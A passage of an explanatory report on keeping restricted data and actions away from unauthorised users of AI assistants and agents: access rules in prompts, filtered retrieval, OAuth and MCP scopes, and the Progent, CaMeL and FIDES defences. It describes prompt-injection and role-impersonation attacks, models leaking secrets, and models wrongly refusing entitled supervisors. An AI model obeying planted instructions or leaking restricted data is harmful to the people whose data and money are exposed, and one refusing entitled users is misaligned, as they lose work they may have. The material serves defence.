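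The benefit to authorized users was less consistent. The private experts raised the success rate from 51% to 72% on one outside test of tool use, but left it at about 15% on another. A provider can use the switch to sell a new ability to some customers, but can't use it to withhold anything the public model had already learned.

None of these methods controls what a model reads while it works. An agent whose virology module is turned off can still use a search tool to open virology papers and summarise them, though perhaps less skilfully.

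### How far this is from the models people use

GRAM's largest test used a model with 5 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of text, and the Tiered Language Models were much smaller. In related work, Huang and Singh's main model had 30 billion parameters, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to models of up to 32 billion. But both studies added new parts to finished models, which is much easier than keeping subjects apart while training a model from scratch.

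Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text but did not test whether anyone could use them to do harm. They also don't know what happens to the separation when a provider later trains the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Such training could spread knowledge of a sensitive subject back into the core if its examples discuss that subject.

GRAM's creators haven't tested it in a production system, and they expect that building one would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. In September 2026, Vanagas and colleagues wrote that deployed safeguards vary between users only outside the weights, through different filters, access tiers or separate models. A provider interested in GRAM could first try it on a small commercial model, with one subject that is easy to label, to learn how much the separation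 worsens the model for ordinary customers before risking a frontier training run.

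## Keeping an application's data from users who may not see it

Switching off part of a model does not protect the documents that an application gives it to read. Suppose a company builds a staff assistant that answers questions about pay. Employees may see their own salary, managers may see their team's, and payroll clerks may see everyone's. If Leo's coworker Priya, their manager Marcus, and the payroll clerk Dana each ask what Leo earns, the assistant should tell only Marcus and Dana.

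The company could build the assistant in three ways:

| Design | What the model has when Priya asks | What keeps the figure from her | Likely cost to Marcus and Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve everything and tell the model to withhold | Leo's salary and a rule against telling her | The model's obedience | Mistaken refusals |
| Filter by the user's rights before retrieval | Only records she may see | Ordinary software | Missing results when the rights are out of date |
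| Train a separate component for each clearance | Weights trained on documents she may see | Software that picks the component | Weaker answers, and retraining when documents change |

### Telling the model the rules

The first design is the easiest to build, since the developer only has to write the rules into the system prompt. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, tested a case very like Leo's. They invented a company with 45,233 employees and put thousands of questions about them to seven models. Each prompt contained the record in question, five other employees' records and two rules: people may see their own data, and only HR staff and a person's supervisor may see anyone else's. These four models did best overall:

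| Model | Authorised requests answered correctly | Supervisors' requests answered correctly | Unauthorised requests refused correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 96% | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 59% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen-32B | 95% | 90% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% | 24% |

Even Grok-2 would have mishandled about a third of Priya's requests, almost always by giving her the data. Llama 3.3 served honest users well mainly because it answered nearly everyone. GPT-4o too often refused supervisors, so Marcus would often have failed to get a figure he was entitled to. When users falsely claimed in their message to be the employee they were asking about, no model handled more than 51% of the requests correctly.

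In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tried adding a second step. After one model turned the question into a database query, another checked whether the user's role allowed access to every table and column in it. On one of their two test sets, adding the checker raised the share of forbidden questions that GPT-4o mini refused from 76% to 95%. About 22% of the refusals were still mistaken, down from 35%. All the systems became less reliable as the policies grew longer and more complex.

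The answer key for this test came from ordinary software that compared each query with the role's permissions. A company can use such software as the checker instead of a second model. If Leo's salary is in a database with correct permissions, and the database runs each query under the user's own login, it will reject Priya's query however she words her question.

### Steering the model away from restricted data

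Free text is harder to check than a database query. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models medical records and asked them questions on behalf of users with different permissions. Without access rules, both models disclosed restricted details in about 97% of cases. With the rules in the system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B still did so in 9% and Qwen2.5 7B in 42%.

Sun and colleagues' own method, PERMIT, changes the model's activations rather than its weights. They found that activations differ consistently between permission levels, and that a few directions account for most of the difference. PERMIT shifts the activations along such directions to suit the user's level. Leakage fell to 0% in Llama and 2.5% in Qwen, and permitted answers stayed about as accurate as without any rules. When users pretended to be administrators or told Llama to ignore its rules, it leaked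 in 1% of cases with PERMIT and 14% with the prompt alone.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that needs no training. The method averages the activations from sample questions for each department to get an anchor. If a new question produces activations near the anchor for the user's department, the model answers normally. If the activations are far from that anchor, the system refuses. At intermediate distances, it steers the activations towards the permitted anchor and away from the others. Attackers who impersonated another role succeeded 28% to 31% of the time against rules in the prompt, compared with 8% to 10% against this method. Answers took 10% to 25% longer than with the unmodified model.

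Even so, nearly one in ten impersonations worked. Sun and colleagues describe PERMIT as an addition to ordinary access control rather than a replacement for it, and they offer no formal guarantee. Both methods also leave the restricted data where the model can use it, and the tests of both counted only what an answer openly disclosed.

### Leakage from a model that refuses

The models in those tests were small or are now about two years old, and newer ones are better at refusing a direct request. But a refusal doesn't prove the secret is safe. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request. The researchers then gave them harmless tasks and trained a decoder, a separate small model, to guess the number from the text of their answers.

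| Length of the secret | Best result | Result by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | Every number recovered (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% of numbers recovered (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits recovered (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 10% |

These results come from the combination of task and decoder that worked best on each model. Numerical tasks leaked the most, and open-ended tasks leaked almost nothing. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked nothing measurable when the secret had four or more digits.

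Fairoze and colleagues think the secret leaks because the model avoids writing it. A model would normally write 47 occasionally when a task calls for two-digit numbers, so if it has been told to protect 47, the number's absence becomes noticeable over enough answers. When they placed several numbers in the context, the decoder could recover only the protected one, which supports this explanation. Stricter instructions could also make the leak worse. With Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder did no better than chance when the instruction was a single terse line, but recovered 64% of digits when it was a long, emphatic policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked under every wording.

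The attack works only if the observer knows which model the application uses and how long the secret is, and can query the same model beforehand to train the decoder. The developer's instructions must also single out a particular value to protect. Priya is unlikely to go to this much trouble to learn Leo's salary, but someone trying to learn the price in a takeover bid might, and could reuse the decoder on other applications built on the same model.

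A second experiment, closer to a staff assistant's work, tested whether routine writing by Claude Opus 4.6 showed that a personal detail, such as a health condition, had been in its context. With false alarms held to 2.4%, a trained classifier detected 14% of the details that were present, and a model looking for open mentions detected 8%. The leak was much weaker than the one with numbers, and the experiment covered only one person's profile.

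Prompt injection was far more effective. In a third experiment, an attacker used it to recover a full Social Security number from a personal agent in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model gave the number when simply asked.

The safest design rule is therefore to keep data out of the context if anyone who will read the answer isn't allowed to see it. A model that never receives Leo's salary will give Priya the same answers whatever he earns. The rule covers every reader, not only the person asking, so if Marcus has the assistant draft an email to Priya, the assistant should work from a fresh context without the team's pay records.

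Some permitted questions depend on restricted data. Priya might ask whether she earns more than the average for her grade. Ordinary software can compute the answer and pass the model only "yes" or "no". It should decline when the group is so small that the answer would reveal one person's pay.

### Filtering before retrieval

The second design follows this rule. An application with permission-filtered retrieval would handle Priya's question in these steps:

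1. When the company adds a document, software splits it into passages called chunks. It stores each chunk with an embedding, for searching by meaning, and a list of the groups that may read it.
2. Priya logs in, and the company's identity system sends the application a signed token that says who she is. The application never takes her identity from the conversation, so typing "I am Leo" gains her nothing.
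3. The application looks up which groups she belongs to, such as "all staff" and "engineering".
4. The search considers only chunks that one of those groups may read, and picks the closest matches.
5. The application asks the system that holds the original documents whether Priya may still open each one.
6. The model receives the remaining chunks and writes an answer.

Marcus's login adds a group that can read his team's pay records, and Dana's adds one that can read everyone's. All three use the same model with the same system prompt.

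The application has to filter out chunks the user may not read before it ranks the rest. Suppose the search takes the ten closest chunks, and nine come from payroll files that Priya may not read. If the application removes those nine after ranking, she is left with one chunk, even if the staff handbook has several useful passages a little further down the list. If it filters first, all ten can come from documents she may read.

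Fazlija and colleagues object that filtering whole documents is too crude. An HR file may contain office addresses as well as performance reports from several departments. Hiding the file would keep Marcus from reports he needs, but showing it would give him reports on other managers' staff. Attaching access rights to each chunk solves much of this problem if someone splits the file where the rights change. A user could still combine harmless passages to work out a restricted fact.

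A developer also has to decide what to tell users when the filter removes something. "You don't have access to the restructuring plan" confirms that there is one. "I found nothing" hides the plan but may leave an honest employee unaware that they could ask for access. To avoid revealing whether a particular search was filtered, the assistant could say after every unsuccessful search that there may be files the user can't open, and name someone to ask.

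### Out-of-date rights, saved answers and memory

The search index stores a copy of each document's access rights, and these copies go out of date. If the index updates once a night and Marcus moves to another department, he could keep reading his old team's pay records for up to 24 hours, or about 12 on average if people move at random times. The check in step 5 prevents this, and it adds little delay because the application checks only the few chunks it is about to use. The check doesn't help the team's new manager, whose search will miss the pay records until the index updates.

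Saved answers can bypass the filter. Many applications save answers to common questions to avoid paying for the model twice. If Dana asks for the highest salary in engineering and the application matches questions by wording alone, Priya can get Dana's answer by asking the same question. The application should save each answer with the access rights needed to produce it, and reuse it only for people who have all of those rights. If the question contains "my", it should also reuse the answer only for the person who first asked. The application will pay for the model more often, but everyone with ordinary staff access can still share answers about holidays and expenses.

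An assistant that remembers past conversations needs similar care. A note from a meeting with Marcus might mention Leo's pay, and if the note is in a shared project memory, the assistant might use it months later to answer Priya. Each user should have a separate memory, and any shared note should keep the restrictions of the documents it came from. Private memories need checking too, because Marcus's would still contain his old team's salaries after he changed teams.

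Microsoft now applies a version of this idea to files that Copilot creates. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) explains that since July 2026 these files have inherited the highest sensitivity label found in the data Copilot used. The label depends on the sources, not the text itself, so a report that takes only a harmless date from a highly confidential file is also labeled highly confidential. Its author has to correct the label before sharing the report widely.

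### Where Copilot's limits have failed

A filter that applies the company's permissions correctly will still expose files if those permissions are too broad. According to John, the usual causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot and publishes a plan for fixing it. A company can also hide sensitive sites from Copilot while reviewing them, but people with access to those sites then have to find the files themselves.

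Companies can add a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with a certain label. The label's name has no effect by itself, and a file can be marked "Highly Confidential" when no such rule exists. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) therefore advises checking which usage rights the label grants and whether a Copilot rule applies to it. It also lists citations and titles among the things that can still leak once a rule is working. A title like "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" could reveal a planned restructuring to someone who may not open the file.

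One of these rules failed in early 2026, as Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recounts. On 21 January, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that whole threads in those folders, including incoming messages, were presumably exposed too.

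The fault doesn't seem to have shown anyone a colleague's secrets. In a statement reprinted by WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Microsoft said the fault concerned emails that users had written themselves, in their own folders. But companies use these rules to keep some material away from AI tools entirely, and the rule failed to do that for at least two weeks. Office365ITPros observes that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test. After the fix, it sent a labelled message about an imaginary "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. This test would have caught the fault, and any company could repeat it regularly in every folder.

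*Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) describes a different kind of flaw, reported in June, that exposed company files and login codes. Filtering by the user's rights does not stop this kind of attack, because the victim is entitled to see what Copilot retrieves. The defence has to limit where Copilot can send that data.

### Models trained on restricted documents

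Retrieval gives a model facts but may not teach it a company's vocabulary or writing style, so a company might train a model on its own emails and reports. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn that such a model can leak confidential training data to unauthorised users. Filtering what the model retrieves can't prevent this, because the information is already in its weights.

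Training one model per department would keep each department's information separate, but each model would learn from too little text. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) uses all the documents. It divides the departments into two groups, trains a submodel on each group's documents, and combines the two submodels' predictions for every token. A token's combined probability is high only if both submodels give it a high probability.

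Suppose only the first of the two submodels has read that a factory in Leeds will close, and ten towns are possible. DOMBA divides the probability each submodel gives a town by that submodel's typical probability (the geometric mean of all ten). For each town, it keeps the smaller of the two results, then rescales the ten it has kept to add up to 100%.

| | First submodel | Second submodel | First, relative to typical | Second, relative to typical | Smaller value | Combined probability |
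|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 91% | 10% | 58 | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| Each other town | 1% | 10% | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 | 9.5% |

An ordinary average would give Leeds about 50% and expose the secret. DOMBA gives it 15%, not much more than the 10% that someone would guess without any information. For staff who are allowed to know about the closure, the company also trains a version of the second submodel on their department's documents. Both submodels then give Leeds a high probability, so the combined model gives the answer.

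Segal and colleagues tested this on film reviews and recipes, treating each film or type of dish as a department. They used a very small model from 2018.

| Recipe test | One model trained on everything | Separate model for each dish | DOMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting permitted text (perplexity, lower is better) | 15.6 | 27.9 | 16.9 |
| Success in telling secret ingredients from others (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.81 | Not tested, since it never saw the others' data | 0.54 |

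DOMBA predicted permitted text almost as well as the unprotected model and hid nearly all restricted text. On film reviews, its secrecy score was a less reassuring 0.62. It also has to run two submodels for every answer, and no secret may appear in both groups of documents. Leo's salary could easily appear in both a payroll file and an email from Marcus. If the file and the email were in different groups, both submodels would learn the salary and DOMBA would not hide it.

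*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) keeps the documents apart more strictly. The method groups documents that require the same credentials into domains and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each domain. The surrounding system uses the login to determine which domains a user may access and activates only the matching adapters. Users never see or control the list of permitted domains. An adapter that wasn't trained on payroll files can't reveal them, however Priya words her question.

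People like Dana, who may need several domains at once, are harder to serve. Running several adapters together made the model much worse beyond two domains, and merging them into one also lost quality as the number grew. Training an adapter for each combination of domains worked best, but five domains allow 31 combinations, and a company that needed them all would train on each domain's documents 16 times. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real companies to need far fewer combinations. Adapters also take little storage. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), two adapters and the component that chooses between them added only about 1% to the model's size.

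Leo's salary still belongs in a database rather than in trained weights, because it will change at his next pay rise, and a company can correct a database entry in seconds but would have to retrain the adapter. A company that needs its own model can train it on documents that every intended user may read, and supply pay records through filtered retrieval. Those documents will usually be enough to teach the model the house style. Separate adapters make sense where a whole department, such as a legal team working from years of confidential advice, needs specialised knowledge that others may not have.

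## Giving applications and agents only the permissions a task needs

Filtered retrieval limits what an assistant can read, but an assistant that acts through tools also needs limits on what it may do. OWASP calls the lack of such limits excessive agency, and the 2025 edition of its guidance gives three causes: tools with functions the task doesn't need, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act without a person's confirmation. For example, a developer who wants an assistant to read documents may install a ready-made connector that can also delete them. The assistant could then delete documents by mistake or because of prompt injection.

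### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose Nadia keeps the accounts of a small furniture company. About 200 supplier invoices arrive by email each month, and she wants an AI assistant to read them and schedule the payments. The quickest way to build it is to connect her mailbox, the company's records and its bank account, and accept every permission the connectors offer, which is much more than the task needs.

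| Part of the grant | What the connectors offer | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read, send and delete anything in the mailbox | Read messages in the "Invoices" folder |
| Supplier list | Read and edit | Read |
| Purchase orders | Read and edit all orders | Read open orders |
| Payments | Pay any account any amount | Schedule payments to listed suppliers, up to $2,000 each and $10,000 a day |
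| Duration | Until somebody revokes it | One hour each morning |
| Credentials | The finance team's shared login | The assistant's own identity, acting for Nadia |

The assistant can report to Nadia inside the application, so it doesn't need a tool for sending email. Without one, it can't forward her mailbox to a stranger, even if a message contains instructions to do so. It also never handles bank account numbers. It gives the payment tool a supplier's reference number, and ordinary software looks up the account in the supplier list. Only a person can edit that list, so an invoice with new bank details can't redirect a payment.

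The payment limit needs both a cap on each payment and a daily total. A cap on each payment alone would still let a misled agent make 50 payments of $1,999. Adding the daily total limits the company's losses through the assistant to $10,000 a day. Scheduling each payment for the next working day also gives Nadia time to cancel it.

Suppose 30 of the 200 invoices exceed $2,000 or come from a supplier who isn't on the list. Nadia has to handle those herself, which takes two and a half hours a month at five minutes each. Raising the cap to $5,000 would save her some of that time but put more money at risk. The narrow email permission also means that the assistant misses any invoice that lands outside the "Invoices" folder, and the supplier waits for the money.

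### Delegated access with OAuth

Nadia could give the assistant her banking password, but it would then have all her rights until she changed the password. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a program get limited access on a person's behalf instead:

1. The assistant sends Nadia's browser to the bank's authorisation server, with a list of the scopes it wants, such as permission to schedule payments.
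2. Nadia logs in there and approves the request. The assistant never sees her password.
3. The server gives the assistant an access token, a string that represents this grant and expires after a set time. (It has nothing to do with the tokens that a model writes.)
4. The assistant attaches the access token to every request, and the bank refuses anything outside its scopes.

A thief who steals a one-hour access token can use it for an hour at most. Many programs also hold a refresh token, which lets them get new access tokens without asking the user again. The grant then lasts as long as the refresh token does. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

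An OAuth scope usually specifies a kind of action but not its size, so permission to schedule payments covers a $20 payment and a $20,000 one. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, lets a program request permission to pay a particular amount to a particular payee. If the bank doesn't support the extension, the developer can cap payments in the software behind the payment tool.

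It's also better to give the assistant its own identity, and a token that names both it and Nadia, than to have it use an existing login. The bank can then allow only what both of them may do, and the company can cut off the assistant without locking Nadia out. The finance team's shared login probably has every right that anyone on the team needs, and its logs don't show who asked for a payment. Nadia's own login would limit the assistant to what she may do, but that still includes far more than paying invoices, and nobody could tell from the logs whether she or the software had made a payment.

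NIST is working on standards for this kind of delegation. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to link agents to the people they act for and help access systems tell the two apart. The paper also asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict when it is deployed. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

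NIST argues in a series of blog posts that identity management has had many of these problems for decades and that solutions should start from existing standards. The series began in August with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments, so companies building agents don't yet have a finished NIST guide to follow.

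### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many assistants connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A company that offers a tool runs an MCP server, and the assistant reaches it through an MCP client. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory lists over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day. The protocol's rules therefore affect how narrowly a great many permissions can be granted.

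The latest Model Context Protocol rules, *Authorization* (28 July 2026), build on OAuth. If the furniture company's payment service had an MCP server, Nadia's assistant would first contact it without a token. The server would reject the request and list the scopes it needed, perhaps only the right to read past payments. The client should ask for no more than those. When the assistant later tried to schedule a payment, the server would reject that request too and name the missing scope. The client would then ask Nadia to approve the extra permission. The protocol calls this step-up authorisation.

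The rules also tie each token to one server. The client must name the server it wants the token for, and the server must reject any token issued for another. Otherwise, a token stolen from a calendar service would also work at a payment service. The binding works only if the authorisation server supports it, according to the protocol's security considerations (2026). A server also must not pass a client's token to another service. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that if it did, the second service's logs could attribute the request to the wrong program.

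These rules have some gaps. Authorisation is optional. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate through its standard input and output get their credentials from the computer's settings instead. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the basics, but the protocol's guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server does this, Nadia could see a request for every possible scope on the first day.

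Grants also tend to grow. A client that asks for a new scope should also ask again for all its earlier ones, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, explains that an agent's task may run for a long time, span several systems and need more privileges along the way. But if Nadia lets her assistant cancel one payment, it may keep the right to cancel payments for months. The rules describe in detail how a client adds scopes, but not when it should give them up. A developer can avoid the problem by starting each morning's run with a new, minimal grant.

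### Checking each tool call: Progent

Even a narrow OAuth grant has to cover everything the assistant might do that morning, while any one task needs less. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, add a checker between the agent and its tools. It compares every call with a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. If Nadia asks the assistant to pay this week's invoice from a supplier called Harlow Timber, the policy might look like this, in simplified form:

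```
allow read_invoice      when supplier = "Harlow Timber"
allow schedule_payment  when supplier = "Harlow Timber" and amount <= 2000
```

The checker blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason, so the agent can try another way to finish the task. Ordinary software makes the decision, so nothing written in an email can override it.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. Software then works out whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the checker accepts a new policy *P′* automatically only when

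*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

For example, once the assistant has read that the invoice is for $1,240, the model can lower the payment limit to that amount without asking anyone, but it would need approval to add a tool for sending email.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work, banking, travel booking and messaging while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers automatically approved every request for wider permissions, as a careless user might, which made the test harder. With no changes to the first policy, the attack success rate was 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. On another benchmark, ASB,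 Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. If someone forges an invoice from Harlow Timber for a believable amount, the assistant may pay it, as a busy clerk might. In Nadia's company the money would still go to the real supplier, because the account number comes from the list. Progent also doesn't stop attacks that change only what the agent writes to its user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that a planted instruction might cause the model to relax one. Progent's software would detect that change, but this helps only if the person who has to approve it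 refuses.

### Separating the plan from the data: CaMeL

Another approach is to stop outside text from influencing the agent's plan at all. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads emails or web pages. Those go to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores what the quarantined model writes and gives the privileged model only a label for it, such as "$VAR1". Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

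Under this division, an attacker can't add a step to the plan but may still be able to change a value that passes through it. If the quarantined model reads a doctored invoice and returns the attacker's account number, the privileged model will pay that account without seeing the invoice.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), was built to close this gap. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program:

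```
email   = read_newest_email(folder="Invoices")
details = quarantined_model(email, "supplier, account, amount")
schedule_payment(details.account, details.amount)
```

The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks a rule before each tool call. One rule might require account numbers to come from the supplier list. The account number in the plan above came from an email, so the software would block the payment.

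On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks. Shi and colleagues point out that developers must also change an agent's internal design to use CaMeL, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools.

Companies increasingly have several agents work on one job, and an instruction planted in what one agent reads can reach the others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) applies CaMeL to such systems. In one of its examples, a planted instruction reaches both an agent that queries a database and the agent that coordinates the work. Both agents receive the text as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted and doesn't let it change either agent's plan. According to the paper, CaMeL should cause fewer tasks to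 fail as models get better at planning and writing code.

### Labels that follow the data: FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data and carries the labels through every step of the work. One label lists who may read the data, and another lists who might have written it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result, but anyone who could have written either counts as a possible writer of the result. Suppose Nadia, her manager Owen and the company's lawyer may read a contract, while Nadia, Owen and the warehouse supervisor may read an invoice. Only Nadia and Owen may read a summary of the two. If an outsider wrote the invoice, the summary counts as untrusted, even though the company wrote the contract.

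Before a tool call with serious consequences, software checks the labels. It can require that no untrusted data influenced the decision to make the call and, if the tool sends information to someone, that every recipient is allowed to read it. These rules soon make an ordinary agent useless, because once it has read one outside email, everything it does next counts as untrusted and it can't, for example, make a payment.

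FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data in variables, much as CaMeL does, so the planning model stays trusted. When the plan depends on what an email contains, a quarantined model reads the email and answers in a restricted form. For instance, it could tell Nadia's assistant whether a message contains an invoice by answering yes or no. A planted instruction might change the answer, but a yes or no can't carry a new instruction, so a company may decide to accept that small risk.

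With these checks in force, no attack in AgentDojo achieved anything that the policies were meant to prevent. Without them, an ordinary agent fell for 152. The checks also stopped a lot of honest work, as these results for GPT-4o with no attacks show:

| Tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
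| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

FIDES therefore recovered only some of the tasks that had failed because of the checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to about 16, because o1 handled the variables better. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1.

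Many of the banking tasks failed because they asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. In 44% of banking tasks, the right actions depended on data the agent had to read first, compared with 5% of office tasks. Paying an invoice is a task of this kind, but a system built for invoices could probably do much better than 53%. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without restricted answers, such as yes or no, and Nadia's assistant needs little from an email besides a supplier and an amount.

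Even with FIDES, someone who sees which actions an agent takes, and in what order, may infer something about the data behind them. The company also has to label its data sources before FIDES can work.

#### A more permissive rule

Labels become too strict when an agent reads more than it uses. If the assistant looks through twelve emails to answer a question about one, the answer gets the restrictions of all twelve. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping only the labels of the inputs that influenced the answer. As Costa and colleagues describe the method, it identifies those inputs and has the model write the answer again from them alone. The other emails can't have affected the new answer, so it doesn't need their labels.

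In tests with an agent, this gave a better label in more than 85% of cases than asking the model to predict the right one. That figure measures label quality, so it doesn't show how many of the tasks FIDES lost would become possible.

### How far to trust the comparison

| Defence | Attacks on AgentDojo | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
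| Progent | Success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same | Put a checker in front of the tools |
| CaMeL | Nearly all stopped | 84% and 77% | Rebuild the agent around a program |
| FIDES | From 152 successes to none | 84% and 50% | Rebuild the agent and label the data |

These results come from different experiments with different models and rules, so they don't amount to a ranking. The benchmark has faults too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack has overwritten the details of the bill. No agent could finish that task, so figures for work done under attack can make a good defence look worse than it is. (The figures for FIDES above come from runs without attacks.)

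Cruder defences vary widely in how they affect the number of tasks an agent completes. In the same paper, GPT-4o under attack completed 61% of tasks with no defence, 32% when a classifier checked for planted instructions, and 70% when the user's request was repeated after each tool call.

Newer models also resist attacks better even without an added defence. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. Progent's benefit is smaller than with GPT-4o, but 6.8% is still far too high for an agent that can spend money, since an attacker can send as many emails as they like.

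For Nadia's company, fixed limits in the payment tool should come first, because they apply no matter what the model does. A checker like Progent's is fairly easy to add. CaMeL or FIDES would make more sense for an agent that reads text from strangers and has powers that are harder to limit this way, such as changing the company's software.

### Who writes the policy

Developers know what each tool can do but not what a user will want tomorrow, and users, who know the task, will rarely write rules for it. Progent therefore has a model derive the rules from the user's request. This worked fairly well in tests by Shi and colleagues, where attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time with each model they tried as the policy writer. But a vague request produces a vague policy. If Nadia asks the assistant to "sort out Harlow Timber", a model could reasonably allow it to read the whole correspondence,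 change orders and make several payments.

Progent can combine policies from different people, such as a company, a developer and a user, in a fixed order of priority. The software applies the first policy that explicitly allows or forbids a call. A prohibition at the top therefore holds whatever the user or the model adds below it. An explicit permission at the top also overrides later prohibitions, so the company's own policy should contain mainly prohibitions. Nadia's employer could forbid payments over $2,000 and changes to the supplier list, then let the model decide which supplier today's task concerns.

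### How broad grants and habitual approval arise

People usually grant broad permissions because it is convenient. The Model Context Protocol's guidance lists typical mistakes, including wildcard scopes that cover everything and bundles of unrelated permissions that save the user from later prompts. Such grants are hard to undo because revoking a token that covers all of an assistant's work stops all of that work, so people have a reason to delay revoking it. If nobody measures which permissions an agent uses, excessive requests also come to seem normal.

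Managing access centrally is simpler, but one mistake can give many people permissions they don't need. With Claude, an administrator can authorise a connector once, and employees inherit access through their groups, so they don't each have to judge a list of scopes. If the company attaches the payment connector to the whole finance group, however, a trainee can use it from the first login. A separate group for people who make payments would avoid this but require a little more administration.

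Approval prompts are the usual safeguard when an agent has broad permissions. Willison expected them to fail because people who see too many learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. If Nadia's assistant makes five tool calls for each of 200 invoices a month and asks her to approve every call, she will see 1,000 prompts, almost all of them for harmless actions. With the limits described earlier, she reviews only the 30 invoices that fall outside them, and each prompt can show what is unusual, such as an invoice for $900 more than the order.

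Progent's results suggest that this is possible in other kinds of work too, since only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo widened the agent's permissions and needed approval. Willison was also wary of letting software approve whatever it classifies as low-risk, because attackers look for cases it misclassifies. Fixed caps are safer in this respect because an attacker who works out that $1,999 needs no approval still can't exceed the daily total.

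### Agents with broad access in 2026

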